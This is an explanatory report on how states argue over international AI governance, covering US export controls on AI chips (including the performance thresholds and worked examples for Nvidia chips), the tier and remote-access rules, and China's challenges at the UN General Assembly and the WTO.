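# Export controls or agreed norms: how states argue over the international governance of AI

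## Export controls, consensus and the UN bodies where states argue

No world authority regulates artificial intelligence (AI). Each government decides which AI technology may leave its territory. Since 2022 the United States has used that power to restrict sales to China of advanced chips suited to training or running large AI models. China, supported by many developing countries, argues that all states should set the rules for AI together, preferably at the United Nations (UN).

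China and the United States argued the two positions in the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, urged states to reject "erecting high fences around a small yard" and to stop "overstretching the concept of national security", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. He wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, with norms (shared standards of conduct, which may or may not be legally binding) based on "broad consensus". Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, spoke next. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he told the Council, and he offered American AI technology to allies and trade partners instead.

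Ma named no country and Kratsios did not mention export controls, but Ma was using an American slogan about a fence and a yard to criticize American policy. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described that policy as a small yard with a high fence, meaning few technologies under tight guard. Neither government had changed its position a year later, when the Council took up AI again in September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the two "answered from opposite positions".

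### How an export control works

An export control is a national rule that bans sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, a chip used to train a translation model can also be used to train a model that identifies targets in satellite images.

The American system has most of the parts that other countries' systems have. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, keeps a control list that describes items by their technical properties, which for AI chips include measures of computing performance. An exporter checks whether its product fits an entry and then looks up the destination, since the same chip may need a licence for one country but not another. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes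 and individuals, and anyone who wants to ship specified items to them needs a licence. Exporters may also need a licence for goods that are not on the control list if the goods are for work on missiles or nuclear weapons.

Officials from several departments, including Defense and State, review export licence applications. Depending on the rule for the item, they either weigh each case or start from a presumption of denial. A wilful violation can carry up to twenty years in prison. Besides physical shipments, "export" includes e-mailing a design file abroad and showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in a Californian laboratory.

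A list that covered only exports from the United States would achieve little, since factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a chip with American software and orders it from a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines. The chip contains no American part and has never been in the United States. But if the chip and the buyer fall within the rule's terms, the factory must get a licence from Washington before shipping it. If the factory doesn't comply, Washington can fine it or cut off its supply of machines.

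This reach is a large part of what other governments object to. The rule applies even if neither the government of the country where the factory is located nor the buyer's government consents to it.

### What "consensus" can mean

Appeals to consensus run through the speeches on the other side of the argument, and the word has at least three meanings there.

States adopt a text by consensus when they pass it without a vote because none of them formally objects. The agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) defines a decision as made by consensus if no member present "formally objects" to the proposal. A government that thinks a text useless, or dislikes half of it, can still let it pass by staying silent.

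Under a consensus rule, any one participating state can block a decision. This gives an objecting state more power than it has in the UN General Assembly, where it can call for a vote on a draft but can't stop the Assembly from adopting the text if it loses.

Speakers also use "consensus" loosely to mean that most states want roughly the same thing. Nobody counts how many states agree, and there is no procedure for deciding whether the claim is true.

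Ma used "consensus" in two senses within a few minutes. He asked for AI standards that rest on "broad consensus", meaning wide agreement, and then recalled the "consensus-based adoption" of a Chinese resolution in the General Assembly in 2024, meaning that it passed without a vote. (The resolution was about capacity-building, which is help for developing countries to obtain and use AI skills, computing power and data.) Adoption without a vote does not prove broad agreement, though a listener could easily take it that way. On 26 August 2025, again without a vote, the Assembly settled the terms of a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Four weeks later, Kratsios rejected centralized control. He was not strictly contradicting the resolution, since a panel and a dialogue do not amount to centralized control, but anyone who had read the August adoption as a sign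 of common purpose would have badly misjudged the American position.

A call for consensus can also be a claim to a veto. In September 2026 a Russian diplomat told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Few would object to this as a wish for agreement, but as a procedural rule it would let Russia, or any other state, block whatever it disliked. Russia's speech the year before suggests why the difference matters. In the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate asks the Council to leave military AI to specialised bodies, chiefly the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under a consensus rule. The delegate also says that these bodies have yet to agree on "even the most basic issues, including terminology".

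There is still a reasonable case for a consensus rule. It keeps the states that own the weapons in the negotiations, and a small country can use it as well as a large one. The only problem is that when a speaker just says "consensus", the audience cannot tell whether the speaker wants agreement or the right to prevent it.

### What each body can do

The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose AI rules on every state. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. All UN members must comply with the Council's decisions, and under Chapter VII of the UN Charter it can order sanctions or authorise force.

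The Security Council has used none of these powers on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that by the end of August 2025 the Council had held two formal meetings on the subject and adopted one related statement. In that statement, drafted by Switzerland in October 2024, the Council promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. All fifteen members must agree to such a statement, which helps explain why it commits them to so little. At the end of 2025 four members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a text on AI in their own names. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, noted that the text took no position on how to govern AI, and attributed its careful wording to a division among UN members over whether the Council should have any role on AI.

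The Security Council could not rule on chip exports, because the United States could veto a resolution against its controls and China could veto one in favour of them. Some members also doubt that AI belongs on the Council's agenda. Russia's delegate said in 2025 that AI as a general topic did not obviously fit the Council's mandate to maintain peace and security, and that Western states held too many of the fifteen seats. Brazil made a milder version of the argument at the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), its ambassador said that the largest effects of AI would probably come from its peaceful uses, and that the General Assembly, with its "universal composition", was better suited to a long discussion.

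All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote and no veto. Its resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations, which states can legally ignore. The Assembly can create UN bodies, such as the scientific panel, whose forty members serve in a personal capacity. A state can also force a vote to put the numbers on the record, which is useful to a government that wants to show it has few opponents. Drafts on weapons and security go first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and has the same 193 members. The committee votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually takes up its texts in December. China has taken its complaint about export controls to the First Committee.

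The WTO is a trade body outside the UN. Its basic treaty on goods forbids most export restrictions other than duties, and a licence requirement can count as a restriction. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can request consultations and, if they fail, a panel of adjudicators. If the panel finds a breach and the losing side does not correct it, the WTO can authorise the complaining member to retaliate with trade measures.

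A government can resist a WTO challenge to its export controls in two ways. First, it can invoke the treaty's security exception, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. The United States maintains that each member judges this for itself, but a WTO panel held in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over transit, that adjudicators may review whether those circumstances exist. Second, a government that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case because it has lacked a quorum since December 2019. Appointments to the body need consensus, and the United States, which rejects centralized control of AI, had refused to agree to new ones.

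### Controls that states have agreed on

Export controls can themselves rest on agreed norms. States have negotiated controls with each other for decades, mostly in supplier groups, which are limited groups of states that coordinate their controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material and equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics. The members agree on a common list and write it into national law, but each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

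These groups decide by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its objections have held up many new entries there since 2022. China is not a member, but it has used the consensus rule in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it joined in 2004. It withheld its agreement when India sought to join that group in 2016. At the 2023 meeting of the UN Security Council, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "certain developed countries" of building "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct the technological development of others. He did not say which groups he meant, but "exclusive clubs" has since become a stock phrase for groups of states that restrict technology to outsiders.

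Security Council resolution 1540 goes further than any supplier group because it obliges every state to have export controls. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, with China and Russia in favour, out of fear that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction. States must have laws on the export, transit and re-export of materials and technology that could be used to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, and must check who the end users are. A Council committee monitors how states carry this out. In 2023 the American delegate told the Council that it already had experience with dual-use capabilities, and this resolution was the clearest example he could have given.

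Its history also complicates the argument about consent. Fifteen states voted on it, and their decision bound every UN member. India, which had no seat on the Council at the time, protested that the Council was taking on the powers of a legislature. China voted in favor, and so supported an export control that applied to every member without every member's consent.

China still supports the resolution. In March 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, praised the committee's work and listed resolution 1540 among the important instruments against proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). In the same speech he opposed the "abuse of export controls" under the guise of national security. These views are compatible, but resolution 1540 gives only limited help in deciding what counts as abuse. It deals with weapons of mass destruction and is meant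 above all to keep them from terrorists and other non-state groups, while the American chip controls are meant to limit a state's computing power. For many of the goods it covers, the resolution also refers to lists that governments draw up themselves.

China answers that states have a right to technology for peaceful uses, which security controls must respect. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu repeated this claim in the Council in November 2026, when he spoke of "the legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes". The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains such a right for nuclear energy, which states without nuclear weapons obtained in return for forswearing them and accepting inspections. No comparable agreement exists for AI chips, and one would be hard to write because a state can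 move the same chips from a hospital's model to an army's and leave little evidence for inspectors.

The two camps, then, disagree about who draws up the list, which goods belong on it, and whether the states disadvantaged by it have to agree. Fu told a Council meeting in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine the governance of AI (Zhang, 2024, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*). The United States has never accepted that the countries that make the technology need anyone's permission to withhold it.

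## US controls on AI chips and the reasons given for them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule that added a new entry, 3A090, to its control list. From 21 October exporters needed a licence to send chips covered by that entry to China, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. Until then the United States had mainly restricted particular Chinese buyers, such as the supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The new control covered the whole country, so exporters needed a licence to supply civilian buyers, such as hospitals, as well as military ones.

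The entry covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing performance. The speed of this exchange mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other. The same rule restricted sales of chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

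### The official reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), begins by saying that the Chinese military was using advanced computing to make faster decisions, plan logistics and run autonomous systems for radar and jamming. It says weapons designers were using the same kind of computing for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The bureau also objected to AI surveillance tools that the Chinese state used on its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

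The bureau justified requiring a licence for the hospital by citing military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian companies and the arms industry. It argued that under this policy a seller can no longer tell which goods will end up in weapons, so a control that depends on what the seller knows about the buyer catches too little.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a further reason in September 2022, three weeks before the rule came out. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In his October speech on the small yard and the high fence, he said "chokepoints for foundational technologies have to be inside that yard". The theme recurs in later rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of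 Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites a 2018 law under which national security requires American leadership in science and technology. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rules of December 2024 as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI.

The US aim of keeping a lead over China is harder to reconcile with China's claim to peaceful uses than the military reasons are. A Chinese hospital that could prove what its chips were doing should be allowed to have them if the concern is missiles. But if the concern is that China will catch up, even the hospital's chips matter, because they add to the country's total computing power and free other chips for other work. American officials have used both arguments since 2022, often in the same document, and have seldom said which would take priority if the two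 led to different decisions.

### Why Washington did not wait for others

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the chip control "unilateral" in the rule, and promised to replace it if a multilateral regime adopted one. The obvious candidate was the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia could block any addition to its control list. By October 2022, Russia had been at war in Ukraine for eight months and the United States and its allies had cut off much of Russia's chip supply, so Russia had no reason to help the United States with a control on China.

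This control would have fit poorly in the arrangement even without Russia. Members agreed in the founding document not to use the arrangement against "any state or group of states", and the 2022 entry applied to one country.

Speed was the other consideration. Companies complained afterwards that they had had no time to prepare, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that a delay of six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment and components they were about to lose. A negotiation among 42 governments takes longer than that. (China had an answer ready within ten weeks, in the form of a complaint at the WTO.)

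When Russia blocks an addition to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, like-minded members now write the item into their national laws separately. The United States did this in September 2024 for quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The European Commission followed in September 2025 with an EU list that included items the supplier groups had failed to agree on. This looser coordination involves fewer states than before and has no common procedure, which makes it easier for China to complain about exclusive clubs.

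Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan to join its controls on chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies supply many of the other tools. While these companies could still sell to China, the main effect of the American rule was that American toolmakers lost customers. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did so for certain lithography machines in September. Neither government named China as the target.

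The Dutch and Japanese rules cover chipmaking machines, not the AI chips themselves. Washington relied on its own law to control the chips. Nvidia and AMD, the main designers, are American, and the foreign direct product rule applies to the factories in Taiwan that make their products.

### The technical test, worked through for two chips

Nvidia adapted to the 2022 rule by slowing the links between chips. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) describes the A800 and H800 as tailored versions of the A100 and H100, which the rule had restricted. The new chips had much the same computing power but exchanged data below the limit of 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell them to China without a licence.

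In October 2023 the bureau dropped link speed from the test. It replaced it with two numbers that are still the basis of the controls. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles this figure because the industry counts each step as two operations. Data sheets usually give the doubled figure, so one can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

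Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. The bureau added this measure to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by buying many small chips that are each below it but together equal a banned chip. A small chip with high performance for its size has a high performance density, so the rule covers it even if its TPP is below the limit.

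For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 rule sets these limits:

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip is covered if it meets the criteria in any one row. Exporters needed a licence to send a data-centre chip in part a to China, and officials would deny it by default. They could ship a chip in part b if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days.

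Many American companies trained their models on Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023 and 2024. Its data sheet lists about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, not counting a shortcut for sparse data that exporters must ignore under the rule. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit in a.1. The silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4, and the chip would exceed the limit on either measure.

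Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the company as "perfectly straddling the line". Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both give a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 below the limit in b.1. The H20 appears to be an H100 with nearly half of its processing blocks disabled, and the disabled parts still count towards the chip's area of 814 square millimetres. Its density is therefore about 2.9, below the 3.2 in b.2. A chip of this size would reach a density of 3.2 only at a TPP of about 2,605, so the TPP limit of 2,400 was the tighter constraint.

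SemiAnalysis pointed out a weakness in the test at the time: the H20, one of the new chips for China, was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. TPP measures arithmetic speed, but a model that is producing text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20 has very fast memory. The 2023 rule therefore hampered the training of new models in China far more than the use of finished ones. The government accepted the point in April 2025, when it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence even though it passed the published test.

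The 2023 revision also required licences for exports to more than forty other countries, including the Gulf states and Vietnam, from which chips might be sent on to China. Officials were to presume approval for most of these countries. The revision also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

### Three tiers, and the countries in the middle

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. It also sorted countries into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial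 Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists 18 allies in the top tier, exempt from the restrictions, and adversaries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in the bottom tier, with no access. About 120 countries in between were subject to a quota.

The quota was 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Data-centre companies that met American security conditions could exceed it. The bureau said that it wanted "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". Chips that Washington would not sell to China were reaching Chinese users through other countries, but the quota addressed this problem by treating most of the world as a risk.

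The European Union objected on the day the rule came out. The rule put ten of its members in the top tier and left out the other seventeen, although they all share one market. Ireland was exempt from the quotas set for Poland and the Baltic states, even though they are in NATO and it is not. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", and asked that the whole bloc be able to buy chips without limits.

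India, also in the middle tier, raised the matter directly with the United States. When Narendra Modi visited Washington in February 2025, the two governments promised to cooperate on access to AI processors and to reduce regulatory barriers, while keeping the protections the technology needed. The Gulf states also negotiated, and had more to offer. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The January rule would have allowed the country about 50,000 H100s over three years.

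These governments argued about their own place in the ranking. The EU did not dispute that the United States may rank its customers, and neither India nor the Emirates publicly opposed the rule on principle. None of them responded by asking for the UN to decide who gets chips. Their reaction gives weak support to the Chinese position, which many of the same countries back in general terms at the UN. It gives little more support to the American position, because these governments plainly did not accept Washington's judgement of who is trustworthy as final.

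American companies protested too. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said, in part, that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a replacement but issued none for eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a long period in which companies could not be sure which parts of the old framework still applied.

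### Selling the chips for a share of the money

While the tier rule's status was unresolved, the administration began allowing sales to China of chips it had recently blocked. It stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

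In December 2025 the United States also allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, provided that 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, which Trump called a tariff. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) connects this easing with the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, held after China restricted its rare earth exports. In January 2026 the bureau wrote the change into its rules, and officials now weigh applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions.

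The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,824. The government was therefore offering to license a chip at more than three times the level that triggered a presumption of refusal under its own 2023 rule. The think tank IFP puts the excess at almost tenfold, which fits only if measured against the lowest limit in the table, 1,600. However, Trump refused to let China have the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design.

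The payment is hard to justify on security grounds. A chip that would help China build better weapons would do so whether or not the Treasury gets a quarter of the price, and there is no reason to require a licence for a harmless one. The statute behind the controls also forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. That may be why Trump called the payment a tariff.

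The administration defended the sales more convincingly than the fee. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", while keeping the best chips at home. On this view, the United States preserves its lead by keeping Chinese engineers writing software for Nvidia's chips and keeping Huawei short of customers. The position is coherent, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the same case for years. But it justifies selling a somewhat inferior chip at the ordinary price, and doesn't justify the fee. The fee also gave foreign governments reason to suspect that the controls were for sale.

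The strongest reply to Lutnick's case is that chip sales could greatly reduce the US lead in computing power. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that with no chip exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on the number format that developers use. The ranges are wide, and the worst case assumes very large sales, which licence conditions may prevent. Even so, if US policy is meant to secure a large lead, supporters of the sales have to explain why the country should give up most of it.

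IFP also doubts that American sales would hold Huawei back, since the Chinese government can reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever the US does. This argument gained some support in the summer of 2025, when Chinese regulators discouraged local companies from buying the H20 soon after Trump had allowed its sale to China.

### What applies in December 2026

The United States turned back towards restriction on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order now directs agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The newest part of the control system, it formally repeals the tier rule and makes two large additions.

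A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip can rent time on one in another country. US rules now require exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), counting linked sites together if the operator runs them as one. That is about 760 H100 chips, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and officials will decide case by case.

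The other addition is a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.

All five had been in the middle tier in 2025. Malaysia is on the new list even though it introduced its own permit requirement for re-exporting American AI chips in July 2025. The bureau also warns that other countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". Eighteen months earlier, the administration had cited the downgrading of countries as a reason for scrapping the tier rule. Unlike the old tiers, the new threat depends on a country's conduct, but Washington alone judges that conduct.

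The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of a shop or a social network, because the bureau thinks that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The bureau now separates a harmless use of rented computing from a dangerous one, which military-civil fusion supposedly made too difficult in 2022. This is easier for rented computing than for exported chips, because a data centre's operator can monitor what runs on its machines, while a chip seller cannot monitor how its chips are used. China could reasonably ask why the same method would not work for hospitals.

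The bureau does not list an end to H200 licensing among the main changes in the November rule. A Chinese company in December 2026 can therefore apply for a licence to buy an H200, buy a chip weak enough to fall outside the control list, or rent a modest amount of foreign computing power without a licence. It cannot count on renting a large cluster abroad or getting the best American chips in China.

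This position may not last, because parts of the American government disagree about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called that unprecedented and took it to mean that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had accused Commerce of blocking action for months. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that the tightening came as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi.

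Congress, like the Treasury, has been pushing for tighter controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control law, and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved another that would let Congress block chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that by the end of November Nvidia was promising to support limits set by Congress and to make the cloud companies that use its chips verify their customers' identity and location.

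The administration also runs a programme to promote AI exports. Under an executive order of July 2025, the Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with government help on financing and diplomacy. Kratsios presented this offer to the Security Council two months later. A country like Malaysia is therefore invited to buy American AI while facing a licence requirement for doing so.

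### Whether the controls work

Many restricted chips have reached China despite the controls. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that the company had built its business on not needing to know where its chips went.

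The number of chips smuggled into China is less certain. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips. Nobody outside the trade can check this figure. If it is even half right, IFP's estimate of the lead without smuggling does not describe what happened.

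Renting chips abroad was probably as useful to Chinese companies as smuggling them. Megaspeed International bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, TechSpot reports. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. In its 2023 rule, the bureau had already noted reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers for comments on what to do. It did not issue a general rule until three years later, after the scandal.

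Defenders of the controls can fairly argue that this is evidence of poor enforcement, which should be fixed. There are early signs that efforts to fix it are having some effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. But if a control only works with close supervision of data centres in Johor and São Paulo, it depends on the cooperation of governments that had no part in writing it.

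Critics of the controls most often cite Chinese models as evidence. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, far fewer than American companies were thought to need for a model of that quality. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

DeepSeek used the H800, a chip that the 2022 controls did not cover. It matched the H100's computing speed but had slower links between chips, and companies could buy it legally until the 2023 revision took effect. DeepSeek's results therefore show what good engineers can do with nearly the best hardware of the day, but not what they could do without it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said a few months earlier that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. American laboratories can also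 copy an efficient method and apply it to more chips. Still, Chinese companies have kept releasing competitive models since 2023, so the controls have not stopped them. The controls have at most slowed them down, and any estimate of how much is a guess, because nobody can observe how China would have progressed without them.

Another objection is that the controls are creating the competitors they were supposed to hold back. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon may be gaining an advantage that subsidies could never buy them. A member of Congress raised a similar objection in the Bureau of Industry and Security's first consultation. The Bureau replied only that it shared the concern and would keep the controls as focused as possible.

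For now the Chinese designers are short of chips to sell. IFP expects Huawei's output to fall well below Chinese demand. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main bottleneck as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The United States added that memory to its controls in December 2024. If memory is the main bottleneck, the restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines have held China back more than the better-known ones on finished chips, and the effect will fade as Chinese factories learn to make the memory themselves.

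## China's challenges to export controls in the General Assembly and at the WTO

China began challenging export controls at the UN almost a year before the United States restricted AI chips. In autumn 2021 it submitted a draft resolution on the peaceful uses of technology to the First Committee. Zhang (2021), in *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution*, called it China's first proposal on arms control and disarmament at the UN in thirty years. The General Assembly has adopted four versions, the latest on 3 December 2026. China also filed a complaint at the WTO against the American chip rules in December 2022, and the WTO has not ruled on it in the four years since.

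### What the resolution asks for

In the first version of *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including on "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, and to report back within a year.

In its 2022 resolution of the same name, the UN General Assembly urged member states not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". It also said that export control arrangements should be open to all states and should not restrict peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. Taken literally, this would stop a supplier group from refusing a developing country almost anything with a civilian use.

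China softened that sentence in 2024. The version printed in the UN General Assembly's committee report on the 2024 text requires only that control arrangements be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", and avoid "undue" restrictions. China sharpened the wording elsewhere, so that the Assembly now complained of "undue and increasing restrictions", in particular "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law", and of attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements. The Assembly also suggested that states might draw up guiding principles.

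Neither the 2022 text nor the 2024 text mentions AI or chips. The Chinese foreign ministry linked export controls to AI after the vote in December 2026. Xinhua reports that its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of the rapid development of AI and a widening technology gap between rich and poor countries, then condemned the abuse of export controls to build a "technological iron curtain".

No version of the resolution defines "undue", although its effect depends almost entirely on that word. To reassure doubters, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) that states may control dual-use goods "as necessary" and that export controls help to prevent proliferation. A government could therefore vote for the resolution and keep every item on its control list, as long as it did not consider its own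 restrictions undue, and the United States would say that its chip controls are not.

### Who votes for it

The First Committee approved the first version on 3 November 2021 by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions, so about 40% of the UN's 193 members voted for it. The Assembly adopted the second version on 7 December 2022, again over American and European opposition.

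By November 2024, support in the committee had grown to 102 votes, with 53 against and 25 abstentions. The committee approved the fourth version on 30 October 2026, and the foreign ministry said it had broad international support, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. After the Assembly also approved it in December, Guo said it had again passed with a high vote, but he gave no figure.

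In 2024 all 27 EU members voted against China's resolution, as did the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. Russia, most of Africa, the Gulf monarchies and every ASEAN member at the time except the Philippines, which abstained, supported it. Latin America was split, with Brazil voting in favour, Mexico and Chile abstaining, and Argentina voting against.

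The split closely follows membership of the supplier groups. Of the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 38 voted against the 2024 text, Russia and South Africa voted for it, and India and Mexico abstained. Governments that already help write the control lists see little reason to move the discussion to the General Assembly.

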